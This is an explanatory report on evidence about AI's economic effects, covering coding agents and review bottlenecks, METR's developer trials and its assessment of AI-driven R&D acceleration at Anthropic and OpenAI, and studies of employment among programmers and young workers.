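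Scores on checkable work are also rising quickly, so scores on realistic work may not be catching up. In its November 2026 evaluation, METR called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but only on verifiable tasks. There are also too few judgment tasks to establish a trend. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

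How fast AI improves at realistic work matters more for forecasts than how large the gap is now. Naam's comparison implies that METR's horizon is 33–41 times longer than horizons on real tasks. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's horizon grows by that factor in about a year and a half. If horizons on real tasks grew equally fast, they would lag by that long, which would delay a sudden transformation but not prevent it. If they doubled only once a year, the same gap would take more than five years to close. METR has found exponential growth in several other fields, with very different horizons in each, which offers some support for a delay. But those tests also needed tasks that researchers could score, so they are weaker evidence about work that depends on judgment.

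Steady progress could also produce uneven automation. Whether a model meets 65% or 95% of Epoch's requirements, a person still has to check and repair its work, though the repairs should take less time at 95%. Once a model reliably meets all of them, Epoch can hand over the task, as it has begun to do with basic charts. If several tasks are close to that point, one new model could let Epoch hand them all over at once.

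## Does faster coding lead to more finished software?

Coding agents have increased the amount of code software companies produce, but studies published in 2026 find a much smaller increase in finished software. Much of the gain seems to be lost during code review, where colleagues check a change before it is added to the product.

### From a request to a release

A change to a program usually starts as an "issue", an entry in a tracking system such as Jira that describes a fault or a feature someone wants. The team specifies what the software should do. A developer writes the code, saves it in small steps called commits, and submits a "pull request", a request for colleagues to review the change and merge it into the main program. Reviewers often send it back for revision. After review and testing, the company deploys the change, and someone has to maintain it for as long as users depend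 on it.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts AI tools by how far they help along the path from writing code to releasing it. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, so it speeds up only the writing. Interactive agents edit whole files while the developer watches, and also speed up the preparation of commits and pull requests. Autonomous agents take a task and return a finished pull request, but people still have to review it and prepare the release.

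Specifying what software should do also takes human time. Agoda, a travel booking company, found that AI made individual developers more productive but sped up whole projects only modestly. According to InfoQ's *AI Coding Assistants Haven’t Sped up Delivery* (2026), the company thinks that coding was never the bottleneck and that the hard parts are now deciding exactly what to build and verifying the result.

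### METR's 2025 trial

An early experiment found that AI tools slowed developers down even at the coding stage. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the randomised trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. METR paid 16 experienced developers to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

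Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts had also expected large savings.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many were specific to this setting, so the researchers warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would not help. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that are now old, but the developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant because many claims about AI's benefits rely on people's estimates of how much time it saves them.

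### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from no effect.

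METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than it had a year before, but it calls these data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Too many developers refused to work without AI, which distorted the sample in several steps:

1. Joining the trial meant doing about half of one's tasks without AI. Developers who expected AI to help them most were the likeliest to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to put up with it.
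2. Developers who did join could choose which tasks to submit. In surveys, 30–50% said they held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.
3. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One finished none of these tasks.
4. The trial therefore compared AI and human work mainly on tasks where AI made less difference.

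Suppose developers have 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time on 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If the developers hold back 30 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers the other 70 and measures a saving of only about 14%. Randomisation cannot correct this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit.

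*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD then deliberately favoured a large effect by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and would have shown gains near the top of the observed range. This raised the estimated speed-up to about 20%.

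METR now proposes shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but it would make the work less realistic. METR could also assign each developer to use AI either for everything or for nothing. That would help with the problem of developers choosing which tasks to submit, but it would discourage even more of the people who rely on AI from taking part. Its other proposals are to study records of real work, design better questionnaires and test agents working alone.

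Volunteers who can work normally without AI may also be getting scarce. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites a survey of 121,000 developers in which 92.6% used AI coding tools at least monthly. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure how quickly developers complete tasks, while a company's customers care about what it delivers.

### What happened at about 700 firms

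The most informative study of whole firms is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. It uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. The records include code, pull requests, Jira issues and calendars, so the economists could follow work from the first line of code to the finished change.

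Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could use a "staggered difference-in-differences" design to compare hundreds of them. For example, a firm might finish 100 issues a month before adopting agents in January and 110 a month by the summer, while a similar firm without agents goes from 100 to 106. The estimated effect of agents would be the difference between the two increases, or four issues a month.

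The method assumes that, without AI, early adopters would have followed the same path as late adopters and firms that never adopted. It would overestimate the effect of AI if firms tended to buy agents just as they were expanding. Chen and Stratton reply that the timing of adoption depends heavily on security checks, legal approval and pilot projects, whose length plausibly has little to do with a firm's growth. That is reasonable, although a firm trying to grow quickly might also speed up legal approval.

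A firm also counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers ignore the tool. In a separate post about their research, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from a firm's first business licence. The results therefore describe the effect of a firm adopting AI, which is probably smaller than the effect on an engineer who uses it all day.

Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November, adding data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the new figures:

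| Change after firms adopted coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms studied | 718 | 655 |
| Data end | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished Jira issues | No significant change, 12% at most | +13.7%, borderline significant |

In the August version, agents clearly led to more code, but it was unclear whether they led to more finished work. AI assistants, the earlier tools that suggest code or answer questions, had smaller effects. They raised commits by a statistically significant 9%, but the increases in lines of code and pull requests could have been due to chance.

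Counting issues would understate the gain if engineers had started putting more work into each one. To check, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found that the average predicted time had not changed. The issue count could still miss other improvements. Jellyfish suggests that engineers may spend the time they save on more testing or on cleaning up old code, and that firms may be keeping agents away from their most important features.

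Slower code review is a more direct explanation for the missing output. After firms adopted agents, reviewers left more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision. In the November version, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. Woodruff reports that pull requests waited longer for a reviewer and then took longer to review. Firms shifted labour from coding to review, with coding labour falling by an estimated 22.7% and review labour rising by an estimated 43.4%.

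The November estimate of 13.7% is above the 12% that the August data had ruled out. The common summary that agents produce more code but no more software is therefore out of date, though the two results don't contradict each other because they cover different periods. Pass-through, the share of a gain on one task that appears in the firm's finished output, was a little under a third when measured from the rise in lines of code. The improvement could come from better models, firms learning to use agents, or the change in which firms the study covers. Neither version of the study covers the models released in autumn 2026, which could raise output by writing code that needs fewer corrections or lengthen the queue by writing more code.

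The August version found no significant effect on employment. It rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total workforce, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in their number of engineers, so a loss of 12 engineers per 100 could have gone undetected. The design also cannot detect a change that affects adopters and non-adopters equally, such as an industry-wide slowdown in hiring.

In interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) found few layoffs but reduced hiring. The companies also said their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. If so, more of the gain from faster coding may reach finished software as more firms reorganise, even without better models.

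### From code to releases and users

Demirer and colleagues found that the gains from AI shrank even more between code and finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They compared each new user of an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year were using AI privately. They also ran tests with tools that don't use AI, to help check that developers weren't simply adopting new tools when they were about to be busy.

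Developers who had adopted autocomplete and both kinds of agent increased their output by these factors:

| Output | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues found a 180% increase in commits, while Chen and Stratton reported 20% in the August version of their paper. One reason for the difference is that Demirer and colleagues followed individuals who had chosen to use the tools, rather than everyone at firms that had bought them. Their figures also combine the effects of three generations of tools, and the gains were larger among less active developers. In both studies, much of the increase in code is lost before release.

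To explain the losses, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and new effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for human work in later stages. If the earlier stage's output became unlimited while the later effort stayed fixed, the later stage would hit the same weak-links ceiling that Jones and Tonetti calculated for the whole economy. If, before AI, 1% more input from the earlier stage raised the later stage's output by 0.5%, unlimited input would raise it by only 26%. If 1% more input had raised output by 0.9%, unlimited input would slightly more than double it. These ceilings assume that developers don't move their time to the later stages, but developers at the firms in Chen and Stratton's data did.

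More releases may not lead to more use either. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, mildly in Google Play, and little on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or whether people need more time to find them.

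Counts of software releases and app-store listings exclude software that companies build for themselves. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying software because they could build it in-house with coding agents. Public counts therefore omit some of AI's contribution, though Chen and Stratton's data should include internal projects if a firm tracks them in Jira.

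### Has code quality fallen?

In the November version of Chen and Stratton's study, bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents. Woodruff had expected overworked reviewers to start approving changes without reading them properly, but he writes, citing these data, that he was wrong about the typical firm. He adds that companies that pay to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports do not measure outages.

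An analysis by Jellyfish and OpenAI is harder to interpret. At the companies with the highest AI adoption, 9.5% of pull requests fixed bugs, compared with a baseline of 7.5%. AI may have caused more bugs or helped teams fix more of them. The share of pull requests that undo earlier changes, usually after a serious failure, did not rise by a similar amount.

Quality has therefore stayed stable at these firms partly because human reviewers check the code. If a company removed human review because bug reports had stayed flat, they could start to rise.

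### Will AI take over review?

Review could limit software output for many years, or it could be the next task that AI learns to do. The case for a lasting limit is that AI review tools are already common and have not removed the queue. In Chen and Stratton's November data, 79.1% of firms had adopted such tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. A firm cannot quickly hire people who know its code. Such people may also become scarcer, because engineers used to learn a program by writing it and agents now write much of the code.

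But writing code also needed people until recently, and today's review tools are weak evidence about later ones. AI could shorten the review queue by writing code that needs less correction. AI also doesn't need to improve review as much as it has improved coding. In the model that Demirer and colleagues use, a given improvement raises final output more when it comes later in the process, because fewer human stages remain to limit its effect. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers expect better AI to address the bottlenecks.

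Jellyfish tried AI review with 18 of its own engineers, and the number of pull requests they completed more than doubled. The company says the engineers had started shipping code differently, not writing more of it, and warns that more pull requests do not automatically mean more productivity. The trial suggests that AI can speed up the flow of changes, but not that it doubled the amount of finished software.

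How much human review will remain depends on what the software is for. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) contrasts a lone developer who has no users with a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. The lone developer can let an agent check the code and fix whatever breaks. A bank has much more to lose, and would probably want an engineer to approve changes to its payment system long after AI reviewers had become as accurate as people. AI will therefore probably take over review unevenly, starting where mistakes do little harm.

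Chen and Stratton simulated how the speed of review affects software output. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031, or about 9.5% a year over five years, and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4% over the same period, or about 35% a year. Software output could therefore grow quickly for several years even with slow review, although the simulation depends on how the economists expect coding to improve. In the fast case, teams would also need enough good specifications to keep the agents working, and the app stores already show that extra software does not guarantee extra use.

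Such potential gains give managers a strong reason to speed up review, and Woodruff worries that some will do it by checking less. Approval times would fall whether AI had really taken over the task or people were just checking less, and firms would learn which had happened only from the bugs and outages of the following months.

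## Is AI speeding up its own development?

Forecasts of a transformation within a few years depend most on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Today's agents can't do much ordinary office work unaided, so people who expect sudden change are counting on faster AI research to produce much better agents. Faster research is also their main answer to the objection that slow adoption and persistent bottlenecks will delay the change.

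Claims about acceleration can refer to three quantities:

- **Time saved** is how much faster researchers get through their work.
- **Research output** is the number of useful improvements they find, such as algorithms that get the same result with fewer chips.
- **Capability progress** is how quickly new models improve on earlier ones.

The gain usually shrinks along the way, because experiments and training runs also need chips.

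### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on capability progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary by the AI news site Bot Mutiny, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

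The measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Unreleased models make a big difference to this result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the data from public models alone. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR worked from Anthropic's records and did not try the unreleased models itself. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the evidence that best supports a lasting acceleration.

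The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the scores, and other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers, rather than Anthropic's alone, gave 1.4 times. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores could be the better guide.

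Readers cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

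Anthropic has reasons to want both high and low estimates of how much AI speeds up its research. It has filed to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress appeals to investors. But its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI, and crossing it would presumably bring more duties and scrutiny. In a public document in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

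METR took no payment, but it has an interest in keeping its access to companies, and it disclosed that criticising redactions could jeopardise that access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. But METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so they were probably not looking for a dramatic result.

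### What else could have caused it?

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when progress first sped up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but at least two other possible causes remain.

The spread of reinforcement learning made models much better at tasks that a program can check. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that this boost would fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up such a sizable share of spending on computing power that companies could no longer expand it much faster than everything else. The fast growth in time horizons had not slowed by November, but more than a year of the predicted period remains.

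The other candidate is the computing power that researchers use for experiments, as opposed to training finished models. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labour and experiment compute both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the proportional gain. Applying that split to METR's 80% would attribute about 44% of the acceleration to AI's labour. Tadepalli's own estimate is also below half. This argument is a serious possibility, but the extra chips are inferred from Anthropic's incentives, not measured. Even if it is right, AI may have started the process by making the extra chips worth using. But each further speed-up would then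 need more chips, and no company can produce chips as quickly as it can start more copies of a model.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If capability progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates the size of that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

1. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more training compute. If the growth of training compute stays the same, algorithms must supply the whole increase. If they supplied half of earlier growth, they must now improve three times as fast. If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.
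2. Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, and experiment compute does not change, progress rises with the square root of research labour. Tripling progress then requires nine times the labour. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for progress, to allow for uncertainty, which gives four to nine times for labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months of this, researchers might need to be about ten times as fast just to keep up the new pace.

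Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. This is close to Cotra's figure but only weakly supports it. Cotra's figure could easily be too high or too low, and people are bad at judging their own speed, as METR's 2025 trial of developers showed. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

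Such a figure is also easy to misread. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a demanding definition of a fourfold gain: AI helps the company as much as having its technical staff do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely in April 2026.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of research output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Tom's Hardware adds that nobody had audited the figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

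### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this figure counts how long agents run, not what they discover. It therefore does not mean that research had become three times as fast.

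Agents' success rates are more informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, twice the share in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs a trained model for its users.

This unevenness limits what we can learn from the average. An agent that watches a training run overnight lets a researcher sleep and reduces wasted chip time. But if engineers still have to write most of the difficult code, that work will take up a larger share of their time and determine how fast the project moves. OpenAI's September report likewise warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the company's measures of activity. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents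 wrote, and people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The success rates may also be somewhat too high. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. The excluded tasks probably include many that depend on judgement, where agents tend to do worse.

OpenAI, too, has a stake in the answer. It had publicly promised an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and its own measurements showed that it had met the goal. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI published the September report at about the same time as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A company has reason to stress how fast AI is advancing whether it wants investment or regulation. But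 OpenAI also published the 25% figure, which doesn't support the case for either particularly well.

### Does the loop feed itself?

A doubling of progress could be a single step up or the start of a continuing acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the research feedback loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings imply about each:

- **From capability to labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in effective labour.
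- **From labour to total research effort.** He thinks this link is stronger than he did, but still considers it plausible that a shortage of chips will hold research back.
- **From effort to capability.** He has raised his estimate of this link only slightly.

His argument about chips matters most, because the economists' case against an explosion rests largely on scarce inputs. If experiments were a severe bottleneck, extra labour should have made little difference, yet progress doubled. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, the weak-links ceiling means that even unlimited labour could only double the speed of algorithmic progress on the same chips. Cotra's calculation requires this progress to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, so an elasticity of 0.5 would be too low.

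That conclusion holds only if Anthropic's researchers did not also get many more chips for experiments. If Tadepalli is right that they did, the doubling is much weaker evidence against a bottleneck. The extra chips would also weaken another of Davidson's arguments, that anyone who accepts the faster progress must believe at least one of the three links is stronger than they thought, because the chips could have produced the same speed-up even if no link was stronger.

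Davidson himself expects that a chip shortage might start to matter later. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O’Shei, 2026) argues that cluster time, power and clean data limit how fast engineers can test ideas, however quickly they write the code. An episode at OpenAI fits this argument. When new security rules restricted work on its Astra models in August, the chips assigned to them in one set of training experiments fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, which suggests that researchers had plenty of experiments waiting.

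*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence against O'Shei's view, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR also reported that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

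The record since October 2025 is too short to show whether progress will keep accelerating. Epoch AI tests measures of capability for acceleration by comparing a straight line, a line with a single break and several steepening curves. A break would fit a one-off boost from reinforcement learning, and a steepening curve a feedback loop. The two can look much the same with only about a year of data after the change.

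Davidson treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. He adds that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress did not then accelerate by itself. Mowshowitz is less cautious and thinks progress is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

### From the laboratory to the economy

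Work at AI companies is unusually easy to speed up with AI, partly because these companies can spend so much on it. In its November report, OpenAI said the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, about four times the level in mid-August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, far more than most employers could justify spending to help one office worker. Prices may fall, but for now these researchers' gains are weak evidence of what an accounting firm would get from the same models.

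AI companies' sales are a rough measure of how much customers value their models. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to grow faster for the combined rate to rise. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

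Faster AI research affects the rest of the economy mainly by bringing better models sooner. Suppose transforming a profession requires six more years of AI progress at the old pace, and then six years for its firms to reorganise. Doubling the pace of research shortens the wait from 12 years to nine. For the change to happen within five years, firms would also have to reorganise much faster, and METR's evidence, which concerns well-specified tasks, does not show whether AI can help them do so.

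## What employment, adoption and productivity figures show

Programming is a likely place for AI to affect jobs first, because programmers adopted coding agents early and use them heavily. The United States had more programmers in early 2026 than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but their number was growing much more slowly than before. Young people have fared worse than experienced workers, both in programming and in other work that AI can do. In the whole economy, any effect of AI on jobs is still too small to see clearly.

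### Are there fewer programmers?

Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, use the US government's monthly household survey to track the number of coders. This group includes software developers, database administrators and web developers, and makes up about 3.7% of US employment. Before ChatGPT, the number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year, compared with 1.3% for private employment. Since then, the number of coders has grown by about 1% a year.

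Employment of coders might have been weak only because the industries they work in were weak. To check, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if coders' share of jobs within each industry had stayed the same. Suppose an industry with 1,000 employees, including 100 coders, grows to 1,100 employees. It would then have 110 coders if their share stayed the same. If it has only 104, slow growth in the industry can't explain the shortfall of six.

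By this measure, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before. Over three years, that comes to roughly 500,000 jobs that employers would otherwise have created. Many would-be coders will have found other work, so Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy.

The estimate also depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant, though nearly all still pointed to a slowdown. The timing is also unclear. The gap between actual and expected employment widened significantly only in mid-2024, which would fit a gradual response to better models. But a test for breaks in the trend found one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that the test could not separate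 the effects of the pandemic's end from those of AI's arrival.

Job vacancies fit the AI explanation less well. Openings for software developers on the job site Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, when AI could do little programming unaided. They were mostly flat from 2024 and had risen slightly by early 2026, even though coding agents had become far better. Something other than AI must have caused most of the fall.

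### The gap for young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study three Stanford economists released in August 2025 and revised a year later. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarise the new version in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They use records from ADP, which runs payroll for one in six US workers. They rank occupations by "exposure", meaning how much of the work language models could do or speed up, and compare the most exposed two-fifths with the rest.

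Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other group (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines occurred mainly where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it more as an assistant.

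The 19% compares two groups of young workers and is not the share of jobs lost. A person who moves from one group to the other counts twice, because the first group shrinks and the second grows. Suppose each group starts with 100,000 young workers, and 10,000 who would have become programmers or bookkeepers become nurses or electricians instead. The first group then has 90,000 workers and the second has 110,000, so the first is 18% smaller, although the total number of young people with jobs hasn't changed.

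The gap has also been widening slightly more slowly. It reached 15% by July 2025, after 32 months, and grew by another four percentage points in the next 11 months. An 11% fall since ChatGPT's release is about 3% a year, far below the 13% a year that even the slow end of Amodei's forecast would require.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. When they adjust for how much each firm is hiring overall, the results point the same way but depend more on how the calculation is done.

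### Studies that find little effect

Other research is mixed. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also found that junior employment has fallen, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). An earlier note from the lab describes two more studies. Tucker, at the US Census Bureau, found that early-career hiring dropped just after ChatGPT's release, but some of the trends may have begun earlier. Johnston and Makridis, with data up to 2024, found that employment grew more in sectors more exposed to AI.

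Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), cited by Crane and Soto, found that using generative AI had little effect on workers' wages or employment in Denmark. The Yale Budget Lab found no discernible disruption to the wider US labour market in 2025. Both studies predate today's coding agents, so they are weak evidence about AI's effects in late 2026.

They are also compatible with the *Canaries* results. People aged 22–25 make up about 7.6% of the US workforce. If two-fifths of them work in the more exposed occupations, an 11% fall in that group's employment would be roughly 0.3% of all jobs, spread over more than three and a half years. A study that averages across workers of all ages could easily miss a change of that size. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves see no widespread job displacement.

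Researchers also disagree about which occupations are exposed to AI. Crane and Soto compared two popular measures, one based on judgements of what AI could do and the other on what people use Claude for. Only about half of the jobs in the top fifth for exposure on one measure were also in the top fifth on the other. Nearly all coding jobs ranked highly on both, so conclusions about programmers depend less on which measure is used than conclusions about office work in general.

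### What else changed in 2022

ChatGPT arrived at the end of a turbulent year for technology companies, and three other changes could explain weaker hiring.

The first explanation is that the companies hired too many people during the pandemic. Employment in software publishing grew by about 10% a year between early 2020 and late 2022, then stopped growing. Crane and Soto found that by 2025, total employment in the industries with the most coders was about where pre-pandemic growth would have put it. That suggests a return to normal after overhiring, at least for those industries as a whole. Overhiring explains the young workers' gap less well, because exposed young workers had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since fallen below it.

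Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, accept that rates affect employment but doubt that they explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. This comparison of timing may soon become harder to make, because the Federal Reserve has started raising rates again.

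The third change was to tax rules. From 2022, companies had to deduct research costs, which usually include software developers' pay, over five years instead of all at once. That made developers more expensive in the short run. Estimates of how much research spending fell as a result vary. But coder employment also slowed in industries that employ relatively few coders, where the tax change probably mattered less, and *Canaries* still finds the gap after excluding technology firms and computer occupations.

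Overhiring and interest rates are therefore good explanations for the collapse in developer vacancies in 2022–23, but poorer ones for a gap that was still growing in 2026 and extends beyond the technology industry. AI probably accounts for part of that gap, but none of these studies can show how much.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over 1.5 million people in an ordinary month.

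The number of layoffs attributed to AI also varies widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 such job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts announced that month. By October the figure had fallen 97% to 1,265, the lowest of the year. A few large announcements or changes in how companies explain layoffs can dominate a month's figure, so the fall doesn't mean that AI became less capable.

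Investors may prefer to hear that layoffs are due to AI rather than weak finances. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs because it was better received than financial problems. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made smaller teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. In May, the press linked 3,000 job cuts at the software company Intuit to AI, even though its chief executive said AI had nothing to do with them.

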